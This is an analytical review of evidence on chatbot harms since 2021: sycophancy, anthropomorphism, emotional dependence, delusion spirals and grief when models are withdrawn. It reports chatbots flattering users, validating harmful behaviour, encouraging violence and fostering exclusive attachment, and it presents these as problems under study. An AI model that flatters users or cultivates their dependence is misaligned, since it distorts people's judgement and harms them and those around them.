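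The faulty reward had put users' relationships and state of mind at risk, and OpenAI described the damage in the vocabulary of both communities. The model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, which raised concerns about mental health and "emotional over-reliance". The company said it hadn't fully recognised how many people used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, a use it had seen much less of a year before.

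*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that some users described becoming emotionally dependent on ChatGPT's validation and compared it to an addiction, while many others just found the flattery irritating. By then, "sycophancy" had gone from describing possible future systems to describing chatbots already in use. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the episode defines it as a pattern in which a model "single-mindedly" pursues human approval, which is how Cotra had described her sycophants in an essay about powerful future systems.

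### Lawsuits and a new safety test

Lawsuits also put pressure on companies. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, after the suicide of her 14-year-old son. She alleged that the company had designed a product that drew him into a harmful emotional attachment and had failed to protect him. A federal judge let most of the claims go ahead in May 2025. In January 2026 the parties said they had agreed to settle, so no court has decided whether her allegations were true.

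In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old boy sued OpenAI over his suicide, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him to depend on it and had validated his despair. OpenAI denied responsibility that November, when other families and users filed further suits. These complaints give one side's account, and even if accurate, they can't show how often such harm happens. But the plaintiffs treated the chatbot's warmth and agreeableness as design defects, whereas alignment papers in 2021 had mostly treated misplaced trust as the user's error.

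OpenAI began to mention the two problems together. In a post that August about people in distress, it said that GPT-5 had improved on both unhealthy emotional reliance and sycophancy, and that OpenAI's safeguards needed work in long conversations.

On 27 October, OpenAI announced in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for future models. It defined the concerning pattern as exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of the user's relationships, well-being or obligations. It estimated that 0.15% of users in a given week showed possible signs of heightened attachment, which would be 750,000 people based on that April's 500 million weekly users. OpenAI warned that such rare conversations are hard to detect and that its estimates might change significantly.

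OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that scores on the new test rose from 0.507 for the August version of the model to 0.976 for the October version, where 1 means that every reply complied with policy. OpenAI had built the test from cases that its existing models handled badly, so the low starting score is weak evidence about normal use. Clinicians who compared replies found a smaller gain, with 42% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o gave. The baselines differ, so these figures don't contradict each other. Still, the clinicians agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time across the mental health topics, so the automatic grader's figure of 97.6% compliance suggests more certainty about what counts as a good answer than the experts had.

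The test also scores the model's replies, not users' dependence. A chatbot that encouraged its user every evening to call a friend could get full marks, even if the user always ignored the advice and kept coming back to the chatbot.

### Where the subjects sit in 2026

Anthropic's system cards put sycophancy and companion harms in different places. The Claude Opus 4.5 card lists sycophancy as part of its alignment assessment, alongside the capacity for sabotage. The abstract of the Claude Opus 4.6 card (Anthropic, February 2026) lists "user wellbeing evaluations" separately from the alignment assessment. The July card for Claude Opus 5 groups user well-being with child safety, bias and the company's usage policy, and reports results comparable to those of Claude Opus 4.8.

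The division isn't strict. An Anthropic post on protecting users discusses sycophancy and conversations about suicide together, under the safeguards team. Headings may also reflect only which team runs which test, but they suggest that sycophancy has become an ordinary alignment subject, while user well-being remains mainly a matter for safeguards.

Some alignment researchers have since studied how models affect users' judgement, which the 2023 study of sycophancy had left aside. In January 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who had led that study, and three co-authors published an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude. They looked for conversations that might leave users with distorted beliefs or values, or lead them to act against their own values, which they called disempowerment. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but they were more common in personal matters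 such as relationships. Users tended to give the troubling conversations higher ratings. Transcripts can't show what people did afterwards, so the study measured the potential for harm.

Ifländer and colleagues think such additions are not enough. In their June 2026 proposal for "affective AI safety", they call a system unsafe if it infers, optimises or influences people's emotional states and this causes harm in normal use. Harm includes anything that weakens a person's ability to manage their own emotional life, whether or not the person sees it as harmful. They also count harm to other people. If a chatbot's agreement makes someone less willing to settle a quarrel, the other person is harmed too, even though they never used the chatbot. In the case of the woman and her sister, a test of the woman's satisfaction would not detect any harm to her sister.

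Under this definition, a harm can count even if the person affected doesn't recognise it, so someone else has to decide which feelings are authentically theirs. A user who is happier with a chatbot than with her friends may reasonably object. Ifländer and colleagues compare the problem to adaptive preferences, where people learn to want what their circumstances allow. Philosophers have argued for decades about when an outsider may overrule such preferences, and anyone designing a safety test around this definition would have to take a position in that debate.

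Regulators have had to act before anyone settled this question. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires companies to remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. China's rules on human-like AI services, which took effect in July 2026, require companies to prevent overdependence. Because that duty concerns a user's relationship with the service, a company can't show it has complied by checking replies one at a time.

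Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Situating Vulnerability*, argue that two common approaches will fail. Banning warm language for everyone would take support away from isolated people and might not help, because unlimited access to a chatbot that coolly offers "here are some options" could foster the same dependence. Special rules for vulnerable groups are hard to apply to people who fit several groups or none. Their example is a 78-year-old who lives alone, has heart failure and is grieving for a spouse. They propose that chatbots respond to the situation a conversation reveals, such as growing exclusivity or distress when the service is unavailable, although they accept that age still matters for minors.

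Their case against the existing approaches is stronger than their evidence for the replacement, a framework that has not yet been tested. A chatbot also has to keep track of earlier conversations to notice that someone is becoming more isolated. That raises privacy questions, and Meta's experiments suggest that personal context can make a model more agreeable. OpenAI has tried a limited version by giving ChatGPT short summaries of safety-relevant context. In more than 4,000 evaluations, OpenAI rated the summaries an average of 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so the model will sometimes work from a slightly wrong account of its user.

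### Flattery was easier to absorb than anthropomorphism

The concern about anthropomorphism has changed least since it appeared in the ethics lists. Researchers can measure the part that appears in a model's output. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025) compared Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Mistral Large over several turns of conversation and found similar patterns in all four, with relationship-building behaviours the most common. First-person pronouns and validation of the user were the only behaviours that appeared in more than half of every system's messages.

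Sycophancy tests also check for validation, so a developer who reduces flattery will probably make a chatbot seem a little less like a friend. But a model can correct every mistake its user makes and still speak as though it had feelings.

OpenAI's example of a good reply to an emotionally reliant user illustrates the difference. The user says they prefer talking to AI, and the model encourages them to value human company too, which is what the new test rewards. But the reply begins with "I'm really glad you enjoy talking with me", which Sparrow's 2022 rules would have forbidden because it claims a feeling. OpenAI may have judged that a colder reply would drive the user away when advice about friends could help, and Xu and colleagues would probably agree. By 2025, a leading developer was using human-like warmth as part of the remedy for attachment.

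Users' attachment became most visible when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) studied the protests under the hashtag #Keep4o. Protesters credited the model with a soul, described its loss as a bereavement and complained that they had had no chance to say goodbye. They were self-selected, so their posts can't show how common such feelings were among GPT-4o's users. None of the tests described here would have predicted their reaction, because the tests assess whether a model's reply is acceptable, and these users were grieving over the model's removal.

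## How well do the early lists match the harms measured since?

Checking whether the 2021 lists were right about users requires studying people, because the tests in OpenAI's and Anthropic's system cards score what a model writes. Since 2025, researchers have run several fairly large experiments and surveys. Human-likeness seems to matter less for trust than the lists suggested, at least in casual conversation. People who use chatbots for company tend to have lower well-being, but it is hard to tell which causes which. Some of the best evidence of harm concerns flattery, which the lists barely mentioned.

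### Does human-likeness raise trust?

DeepMind's taxonomy predicted that people would trust a chatbot too much because it seemed human. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 3,500 people that tested part of this prediction. All four researchers did the work at Google, which sells its own chatbot.

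In the first experiment, 1,100 people in ten countries chatted with GPT-4o for about four minutes on everyday subjects such as food. Almost 68% then rated it as somewhat or completely humanlike, and 75% gave it a similarly high rating for consciousness. But when the researchers asked an open question about what had made it seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. About a third mentioned how the conversation flowed, and about a quarter how well it understood their point of view. Many people may have called it conscious only because the researchers asked them to rate its consciousness. The answers to the open question fit the taxonomy's argument that fluent conversation makes a machine seem human.

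In the second experiment, 2,400 participants in six countries each talked to one of four versions of the chatbot. Some versions had a human name, used emojis and slang, and varied how quickly they replied. Some were warm and asked friendly follow-up questions. The version with all these features scored 0.39 points higher for human-likeness on a five-point scale than the version with none.

Participants then played a trust game, in which they chose how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot. In the usual form of the game, the points grow in value and the other player decides how many to give back. Participants entrusted almost the same amount to the most and least human-like versions. The difference was 0.002 standard deviations, and the team could rule out a difference as large as 0.2. They engaged more with the human-like version, scoring about 0.25 standard deviations higher on a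 measure of how much they wrote.

This is good evidence against a simple rule that people trust a chatbot more if it acts more like a person. It is weaker evidence against the taxonomy's argument that fluent language would be enough to create misplaced trust, because even the plainest version was GPT-4o writing fluent sentences. The experiment had no less fluent chatbot for comparison. A trust game also measures whether people expect a fair return from a partner, which is different from believing its medical advice.

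Ratings of the chatbot's competence and intelligence did not change either, which Schimmelpfennig and colleagues think may explain the result. People may trust a system that they consider able and on their side, regardless of its conversational style. The average results did not hold in every country. The human-like features raised reported trust in Brazil, while one human-like version lowered it in Japan. Each version had only about 100 users per country, so another study is needed to confirm these differences.

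Other experiments suggest that designers have limited control over how human a chatbot seems and how much people trust it. In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026), people discussed a financial investment with a chatbot in one of eight designs. Human-like wording did more than the other features to make the chatbot seem human, but the design explained only 1.6% of the variation in how human it seemed to them. *CompanionSim* (2026) reports that women in a US sample trusted chatbots less when the chatbots behaved like companions, while men showed no significant effect. Trust consistently fell when a chatbot made claims about its relationship with the user. Reminders that it was an AI also reduced trust in its competence, so a company can't assume that such reminders will increase trust.

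Emotional closeness may work differently from trust. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert et al. (2026) report that AI created more closeness than human partners did, but only when people thought it was human. This gives some support to the notices that regulators require, because knowing that the partner is an AI seems to remove its advantage. However, the study covered only first meetings, so it provides little evidence about people who have talked to the same companion every evening for a year.

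None of these results shows how often people acted on wrong answers. The last step in the taxonomy's chain, from misplaced trust to unsafe use, is therefore still the least tested, as it was in 2021. Meanwhile, researchers have made more predictions, and Freire and colleagues now list 21 concerns about anthropomorphism in AI.

### What happens to people who confide in chatbots?

The taxonomy also predicted that people would tell chatbots things they would otherwise keep private, and that this could harm them. Later evidence supports the first prediction. PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* describes an experiment in which people disclosed more to a chatbot with a human-like introduction, even though they knew it was a machine. The researchers said the effects "aren't dramatic in magnitude". They also said people judged such a chatbot less friendly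 or trustworthy if it fell short of their expectations. The Next Web (2026) reports that 23% of people under 30 say they have confided in a chatbot before telling a person.

The best-known evidence about the harms comes from *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026. The researchers surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, 237 of whom also donated chats containing 464,687 messages. Only 11.8% chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51% used words such as "friend" or "romantic partner" to describe the relationship. Estimates of how many people have AI companions therefore depend a good deal on which question researchers ask.

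Zhang and colleagues measured companionship in three ways and compared each with well-being, adjusting for how intensively people used the chatbots. Negative numbers in the table mean lower well-being.

| Measure of companionship | Link with well-being | Was the link stronger for people who disclosed more? |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose chosen in the survey | −0.48 | Yes (−0.38) |
| User's own description of the relationship | −0.32 | No clear difference (−0.11) |
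| Share of donated chats about companionship | −0.27 | The model could not produce an estimate |

The link between companionship and lower well-being appears in every row, which makes it fairly convincing as a correlation. The finding about disclosure comes only from the first row. Its coefficients imply that companionship users who disclosed an average amount scored 0.28 lower than other users, that the gap was 0.66 for those one standard deviation above average in disclosure, and that it disappeared for those one standard deviation below.

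People who confide in a chatbot may already be unhappy, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Their analysis of the donated chats makes this quite plausible, since emotional distress came up in 60.8% of the conversations with high disclosure and suicidal thoughts in 18%. People who raise these subjects were probably distressed before they opened the app. Stanford University (2026) notes that confiding in people usually goes with higher well-being, and reports the researchers' suggestion that chatbots cannot share personal information in return. That might explain why confiding in a chatbot doesn't help, but it isn't evidence that doing so causes harm.

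Some of the publicity went beyond the data. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) emphasises people with limited social networks, and Stanford University's account links their intense chatbot use with poor well-being. In the study's manuscript, people with fewer close contacts were more likely to use chatbots for company and disclosed more to them. But the link between chatbot companionship and lower well-being was about the same whatever the size of a person's network.

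In the survey, people who used chatbots more intensely in general reported *higher* well-being, especially if they had few contacts. The manuscript's coefficients imply a slope of 0.36 for people one standard deviation below the average network size and 0.14 for those one standard deviation above it. The positive result is partly explained by the measure of intensity, which includes how proud people were of using chatbots. In the donated chats, intensity had no significant link with well-being.

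The entry in DeepMind's taxonomy was mainly about the risk that companies would collect and exploit what people disclosed. The study surveyed users' well-being, so it can't test that prediction and instead supports a somewhat different one.

### Do chatbots make people dependent?

No 2021 list gave dependence on a chatbot its own heading, although two mentioned it. Fang, Liu and colleagues at OpenAI and MIT ran the first large trial to measure it, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025). They randomly assigned 981 people to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice for four weeks, and collected more than 300,000 messages.

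People who used the chatbot more each day tended to report more loneliness and dependence, whichever version they had. But the researchers assigned the version, not the amount of use, so people who were already lonely may have used it more. Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so the trial couldn't show how they would have fared without one.

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one. The fourteen-day group became slightly less lonely than the one-day group (β = −0.10), met more people in person and spent more time socialising. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after they had gone back to AI (β = −0.16).

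The result is surprising because these people were mostly not looking for company. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84.4% of them. Some said they had asked other people for help when they didn't have AI, so a useful assistant may reduce human contact by making it unnecessary to ask a colleague. The early lists associated this harm with companion chatbots and attributed it to attachment, which was not needed here.

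The experiment provides stronger evidence of causation than the surveys do, but participants knew which group they were in. People who give something up for two weeks may expect to feel better, or may make a special effort to see friends. The effects were also small, and the study measured displacement of human contact more than dependence.

Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, looked for dependence in 114 transcripts from 110 adults who used Character.AI or Replika. They point out that overreliance on factual advice has a fairly clear threshold, accepting a wrong answer, whereas emotional support has no wrong answer to accept and nobody knows how much of it is too much. They therefore defined emotional overreliance by qualities such as being compulsive, exclusive or damaging to autonomy, and listed 14 behaviours that might reveal it in a conversation.

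At least one of these behaviours appeared in 63.2% of the transcripts, but some of them are mild. The most widespread was treating the chatbot as a genuine companion, for example by asking about its "life as a spy". Users in only five transcripts said they had no need to talk to others, and compulsively returning to the chatbot, which people would normally call dependence, appeared once. Five transcripts contained 60.7% of the messages showing any of these behaviours, so serious reliance may be concentrated in a few people.

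The researchers found harm connected with the chatbot in 12 transcripts, or 10.5%. Not all of it came from too much affection. One man told his chatbot that his wife had been unfaithful, and he was distressed that it wasn't a good enough companion when it responded by asking for his name. Nguyen and colleagues note that reliance didn't necessarily lead to harm. Their data could hardly show reliance turning into harm over time, because the median history covered only a tenth of a day among the 63 people whose chats had usable dates.

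Longer studies suggest some harm. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* describes a survey that followed people over several months. Lonely people were more likely to turn to chatbots for company, which seemed to make them lonelier later, though the researchers called their analysis exploratory. According to Rambler's *Ученые проверили, спасает ли дружба с ИИ от одиночества*, a Russian news report, Yunhao Yuan and colleagues at Aalto University compared nearly 2,000 Replika users' Reddit posts from the year before they started using the chatbot with their posts from the year after. Signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts increased relative to control groups.

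The study's control groups make it better than a simple before-and-after comparison. However, people in its 18 interviews said they had turned to AI during loneliness, bereavement or a breakup, any of which could make someone's posts sadder over the following year. They also described benefits, such as having a place to open up or using the chatbot to rehearse a difficult conversation, for example with a manager.

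Nguyen and colleagues cite research in which users credited AI companions with reducing their loneliness and suicidal thoughts. A 2026 review of 12 studies found no proof of true attachment or addiction. That is a reason not to call heavy use an addiction, but with so few studies, it is only weak evidence that the problem doesn't exist. The comfort may also be limited. Fortune (2026) describes a study in which first-year students texted every day with a chatbot designed as an "ideal friend" and showed no drop in loneliness. It also quotes the psychologist Nicholas Epley, who thinks such conversations don't make people feel known.

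Self-selection affects most of this research and can bias the results in either direction. People who agree to donate their chats may have less to hide than people who refuse. In the survey that supplied Nguyen's transcripts, 167 of 303 people agreed to donate theirs. People who post about Replika on Reddit are probably more attached to it than most users. These samples are also weak evidence about the general public. In surveys that Nguyen and colleagues cite, only 4% of American adults use chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice.

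*CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* (Lindahl, 2026) describes how researchers at Carnegie Mellon University are trying to make up for the shortage of private conversations available to study by using court documents and conversations between chatbots and simulated users. Court documents can show in detail how a relationship developed, but only in cases bad enough to lead to a lawsuit. Simulations can cover many more situations, but they can't measure whether real users become lonely.

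### What flattery does to a quarrel

The most important omission from the early lists was probably flattery that a model learns from human approval. A study by Myra Cheng and colleagues at Stanford, published in *Science* in March 2026, compared the responses of 11 leading models with those of people. According to The Next Web, the models affirmed users 49% more often than people did, even when the users described unethical or harmful behaviour. This is a relative increase, so if people took the user's side in 40 cases out of 100, for example, a model would do so in about 60.

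Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with more than 2,400 participants and found that a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made people less willing to take responsibility. Ifländer and colleagues add that such conversations left people more convinced that they were right and less willing to resolve the conflict. This is very similar to the case of the woman and her sister.

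Because the researchers controlled which kind of chatbot people talked to, this experiment gives much better evidence of cause than a survey of companion users. But it measures what people said they were willing to do, and someone who feels less like apologising after a flattering conversation may still apologise the next morning. A single conversation also can't show whether the effect builds up over repeated conversations.

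Participants also trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again, but in the Google experiment, a human name, emojis and warmth made no difference to trust. The taxonomy may have been right that a chatbot's manner can lead people to trust it too much, but agreeing with users could matter more than seeming human. The two studies measured trust differently, and nobody has yet compared the two effects in a single experiment on this scale.

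### Delusions and long conversations

The early lists mostly described harms that a single bad answer could cause. DeepMind's comparison of chatbots with recommender systems was an exception. In an extreme case described by Ifländer and colleagues, a recommender system showed a teenager more than 20,000 pieces of self-harm content before the teenager's suicide, and no single recommendation accounts for the harm.

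A chatbot can reinforce a false belief in a similar way, even if it says only true things. A much simpler calculation than the model by Chandra and colleagues shows roughly how this could happen to a perfectly rational user.

Suppose a user thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, when in fact it is false. An impartial chatbot would mention a fact that supports the claim two-thirds of the time if the claim were true, and one-third of the time if it were false. A flattering chatbot always finds a supporting fact, and every fact it gives is correct. The user thinks there is a 1% chance that the chatbot is a flatterer. After five supporting facts in a row, the user should put the odds that the claim is true at

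(0.99 × (2/3)⁵ + 0.01) / (0.99 × (1/3)⁵ + 0.01) ≈ 10 to 1

The user is now about 91% sure of something false, even though they reasoned correctly. They mistakenly trusted the chatbot's choice of facts, but that trust was reasonable given what they knew at the start.

After ten supporting facts, the user's confidence would fall to about 73%, because such a one-sided run starts to look suspicious. A user who began with a 10% suspicion would never become more than about 75% confident. In this example, a warning reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. Real users may do worse, since they enjoy agreement and don't calculate how suspicious to be.

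Ifländer and colleagues cite an analysis of actual conversations by Moore and colleagues, which covered some 391,000 messages from people who had suffered bad outcomes. The chatbots behaved sycophantically in more than 70% of messages. They were significantly more likely to escalate romantic language after a user introduced it, and when users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged violence in a substantial share of the conversations.

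The analysis covers many messages, but one person in a long spiral can write thousands of them. Moore and colleagues also chose these users because things had gone badly. If chatbots flatter other users in 70% of messages too, flattery alone can't explain why these people came to harm and the others did not. The analysis is useful for describing such conversations, but it can't be used to estimate how often they happen.

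Nguyen and colleagues used language models to detect signs of overreliance in messages, with several messages of context on either side of each one. The models did well on 12 of the 14 behaviours but failed completely on compulsive return and on users saying they no longer needed other people. These are perhaps the two clearest signs of dependence, but both were so rare in the data that the models may have failed only because there were too few examples.

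### Grief when a companion changes

None of the 2021 lists discussed here mentioned what might happen when a company withdrew a chatbot or changed its personality. Nguyen and colleagues cite a study of the companion app Soulmate, whose users described its shutdown as the loss of a relationship. Some reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping. The protests over GPT-4o later showed that people could react similarly to losing a general-purpose model.

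A smaller change can also hurt users. One person in Nguyen's transcripts treated a chatbot as a romantic partner and complained that it no longer sent gifts, flowers and poems. The transcripts can't show why the chatbot had changed, but an update that makes a model less affectionate, perhaps as a safety measure, could easily cause such a complaint.

*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) describes "vulnerability to product sunsetting", the risk to users when a companion is discontinued. It also describes the opposite problem, that a relationship with a chatbot has no natural end. Replika users have reported guilt about deleting a companion or leaving it idle, and some companions have responded that they felt hurt or afraid. One Reddit user, who knew his companion was a program, still wanted to be sure it would be all right if he could no longer talk to it.

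Knox and colleagues hypothesize about these harms but don't measure them. They do give a helpful definition of harm, which compares a user's situation both with a world without the companion and with a world where the companion was designed more responsibly. Suppose a companion comforts someone for three years and then disappears. The person might be better off overall than if it had never existed, but worse off than if the company had given them a year's notice and ended it gradually. By their definition, the second comparison is enough to make this a harm.

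Knox and colleagues give the example of Tamagotchi, a digital pet from the 1990s. Children were upset when a neglected Tamagotchi died, but some of the pets grew up, found a partner and left. A companion chatbot could perhaps end a relationship with a similar story about leaving, although this might offer little comfort to an adult who has just lost a confidant.

Grief also makes the other harms harder to repair. If a company withdraws a model because it fosters dependence, the most dependent users are likely to suffer most. Nobody has established how to withdraw such a model safely.

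### The predictions and the evidence

The labels in the table are those of DeepMind's 2021 taxonomy.

| Prediction or harm | 2021 label | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness raises trust and leads to overreliance | Anticipated | Mixed. More human-like design did not raise average trust in Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' experiment, and the step to unsafe use is largely untested |
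| Trust leads people to disclose more, at a cost to them | Anticipated | Good for disclosure. Zhang and colleagues link disclosure to lower well-being among companionship users, but on only one measure and without showing cause |
| Chatbots cause dependence | No entry of its own | Suggestive. Heavy use goes with dependence, and giving up AI slightly reduced loneliness in Zhao and colleagues' trial, but clear signs of compulsion are rare |
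| Models flatter users, who then behave worse towards others | No entry | Fairly strong for short-term attitudes, from experiments with over 2,400 people. Lasting effects are unknown |
| Harm builds up over long conversations | No entry | Plausible from chat logs and surveys over time, with few good comparison groups |
| Chatbots reinforce delusions | No entry | Possible in theory and visible in chat logs from people who came to harm. Frequency unknown |
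| Users grieve when a company changes or withdraws a model | No entry | Well documented in users' own accounts. Frequency unknown |
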